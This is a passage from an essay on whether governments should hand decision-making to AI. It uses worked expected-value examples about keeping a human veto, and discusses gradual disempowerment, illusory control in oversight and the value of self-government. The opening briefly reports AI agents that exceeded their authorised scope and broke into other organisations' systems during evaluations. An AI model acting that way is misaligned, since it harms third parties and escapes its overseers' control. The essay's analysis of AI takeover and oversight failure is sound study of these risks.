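Events in 2026 showed that p is not zero. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had acted outside their authorised scope and broken into other organisations' computer systems during security evaluations. These agents were doing hacking tasks, so a break-in was much more likely than it would be in a tax office. We also can't calculate p from the disclosures, because they don't include how often similar agents stayed within their limits. But in this example the veto is worth keeping if the system's aims diverge more than once in 125 periods. Ignorance of the technology also poorly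 explains concern about this risk, since many of the people who called for ways to slow AI development work at the leading AI companies.

### Handovers that cannot be undone

A government that underestimates p can correct its mistake only if it can take the decision back. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, and be effectively unable to regain it, even if no AI system ever revolts.

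People have explicit control over institutions through voting and consumer choice, but they also have influence because institutions need them. A government that depends on taxpayers, officials and soldiers has to keep their cooperation. If AI systems do most of the work, it has less reason to respond to what people want, and workers can't strike if nobody needs their labour. Losing influence in one area can also weaken it in another, as when companies that have grown rich without employing many people use their money to influence politics. Voters who later want control back may then have little bargaining power.

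*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes permanent disempowerment from ordinary delegation, which humans routinely do while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. They could still be numerous, prosperous and formally in charge. For example, a parliament might keep the legal right to switch off an AI system but be unable to use it because nobody else could pay pensions or run hospitals.

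The tax office example shows how much reversibility can be worth. Suppose the office thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that p is 0.5 per cent and a 20 per cent chance that it is 2 per cent. Giving up the veto gains 1.5 per period in the first case and loses 6 in the second. Over 100 periods, the expected value of a permanent handover is

0.8 × 150 − 0.2 × 600 = 0

If the office will learn the true value of p after ten periods and can then restore the veto, the expected value is

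0.8 × 150 − 0.2 × 60 = 108

An office that can't undo the handover could instead keep the veto for ten periods while it tests the system, then delegate for the remaining 90 only if p turns out to be low. This is also worth 0.8 × 135 = 108. So a person who would accept a trial but refuses a permanent handover may be making a sensible calculation.

Whether society would drift into permanent disempowerment is disputed. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that makes the problem worse but leaving out feedback that could slow it. He expects resistance and cites reactance as one cause, along with job losses and political organisation. His examples include the Luddites, who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who smashed threshing machines in the early 1830s.

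If Jedlička is right, an emotional aversion to losing control could help keep handovers reversible, even if many people who feel it cannot give a good argument for it. But he acknowledges that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived, and he warns that conflict over AI could turn violent. The speed-limit experiment by Laurin and colleagues also suggests that people may stop resisting once a change looks certain, so reactance might fail at the point where losing control becomes permanent.

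### The cost of refusing

Resistance also harms other people. An official who rejects a better system keeps her authority and suffers little from her caution, while a family may wait another month for benefits the system would have paid at once. *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, an essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch about why people may underestimate the danger of AI, accepts that overestimating a technology's risks means losing its benefits.

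The benefits could be much larger than faster payments. Torres (2019) argues in *Superintelligence and the future of governance* that new technologies are giving small groups unprecedented power to do harm. Some scholars have proposed mass surveillance as a remedy, but Torres objects that the same technologies weaken the state's ability to enforce the law. Torres sees only one plausible escape at present, a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans) and founded on a new social contract. Rendall (2024) returns to the question in *Will we need a machine overlord after all?* and cites Torres.

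If AI government prevented disasters as well as delays, the case for giving up a veto would be stronger. Suppose full delegation would remove a 1 per cent chance per period of a disaster that causes a loss of 1,000. The gain from giving up the veto rises from 4 to 14, so officials should keep it only if p is above 2.8 per cent. But a superintelligence that ruled the world could do more damage than one that ran a tax office. If a divergence in its aims caused a loss of 10,000, the veto would be worth keeping at any p above 0.28 per cent, provided that humans could still catch half of such cases. They might catch none, in which case the veto would be useless and the only protection would be not to hand over power.

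Torres's proposal also assumes that the superintelligence is friendly, which people who fear a handover doubt. Torres recognises this and uses the argument as a reason to prioritise the control problem, which is how to make sure that such an AI improves human well-being. The proposal does not support handing government to the systems we have now.

### Feeling in charge

People can also give up too much control because they believe they still have it. The psychologist Ellen Langer named this belief the illusion of control in 1975 and defined it as expecting a higher chance of personal success than the facts warrant. In one of her experiments, office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Those who chose their own ticket asked for an average of $8.67 to sell it, while those who were assigned one asked for $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

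The workers may have wanted to avoid the regret of selling a winning ticket they had picked, rather than believing that their tickets were luckier. Still, *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk* cites a 1996 meta-analysis of 53 experiments on illusory control, and treats the effect as highly relevant to AI because developers could fail to notice that they were losing control of a system. But the illusion doesn't appear everywhere, since most of the principals in the Zurich experiment on decision rights would pay nothing to roll their own dice.

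The illusion can lead someone overseeing an AI system to accept it when she should refuse. Suppose an official thinks she catches half of the system's dangerous decisions but really catches one in twenty, because she approves hundreds of cases a day. If p is 1 per cent, she expects to lose 5 per period with her veto in place, but the true figure is 9.5. If the system's benefits compared with having no AI are worth 8, she will accept it even though its expected losses exceed its benefits.

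Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that the problem goes beyond poor oversight, because even an AI system that does what people intend can change what they intend. For example, it could recommend the same few options until people stop considering others. A person could then feel that every choice was her own. In the paper's simulations, AI systems drastically changed people's goals and values, even though the systems' influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The simulated people were simple models, so the results show that such drift is possible but not how common it would be among real users.

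Mitelut and colleagues also argue that no evolved mechanism protects humans from losing agency, by which they mean the capacity to control their lives. This may be compatible with Jedlička's expectation that reactance will produce resistance, because reactance begins only when people notice a threat to their freedom. They may protest when a government announces an AI minister but hardly react when officials start to approve whatever the software recommends. If so, the aversion is least useful against losses of control that happen gradually and feel voluntary. Governments would need to measure how often human decisions change the result, because asking officials whether they feel in charge would not reveal the problem.

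### Self-government for its own sake

The reasons given so far for valuing control concern its results. Suppose two countries will always have the same health, wealth and safety, but citizens govern one through elections and a superintelligent AI governs the other. If self-government has value apart from outcomes, the country with elections is better.

John Stuart Mill considered a similar case, rule by a good despot, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He argued that people with no part in public affairs would become passive and their minds would narrow. This is a strong objection to many kinds of AI rule, but it concerns a different outcome, the effect on people's characters. A sufficiently capable AI could perhaps keep its subjects active and curious.

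Philosophers who value freedom from domination have a different objection. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales distinguishes several kinds of power that humans could lose. Humans are dominated if AI systems have illegitimate power over them, incapacitated if they can no longer build flourishing lives, and disenfranchised if humanity no longer influences how civilisation develops. The people in the second country are disenfranchised but not incapacitated. They may also be dominated, since on the philosopher Philip Pettit's view a master dominates his slave even if he never gives an order.

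Power over other people is not always domination. Bales gives the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains, with the players' consent and for their benefit. If citizens had authorised the AI and could dismiss it, its position would be closer to the coach's. Bales leaves open whether every kind of disempowerment is bad, and points out that a cruel dictator's loss of control is different from a democracy's.

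Some people value democracy because it treats citizens as equals. This gives them a good reason to oppose an AI ruler owned by a company, since its owners would stand above everyone else. It is a weaker reason to oppose one that no human controls, because no citizen would then rank above another. The value of self-government would have to come from taking part in decisions that citizens make together, since each voter's influence on the result in a large country is too small to account for it.

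The debunking argument is at its strongest here. The two countries have the same outcomes, so if someone still prefers the first, her preference can't be tracking any danger. She may, however, find it hard to believe that the AI will stay benign for ever, in which case her judgement still reflects the risk that the example was meant to remove. But if she accepts the example as described, understands where her feeling came from and still wants to live in the first country, an antirealist can say that self-government is better for her. A realist who wants to dismiss her preference has to explain why the same argument doesn't also discredit the preference for health.

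If having a say is valuable in itself, that value belongs in the calculation. When p is 0.5 per cent, the tax office loses 1.5 per period by keeping its veto, but the veto is still worth keeping if the say it gives people is worth more than that. People who pay the control premium would then be getting something worth having. But their willingness to pay doesn't prove that a say is worth having, because people also pay for things that harm them, such as cigarettes. Mitelut and colleagues want researchers to protect human agency even if that reduces economic benefit, though they accept that people might be safer and better off if an AI chose their goals for them.

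Citizens could also vote to let an AI govern them. Anyone who values self-government has a reason to respect their decision, as long as they can later vote to take the power back. A permanent handover is harder to defend on these grounds, because it would also bind future generations, who had no vote.
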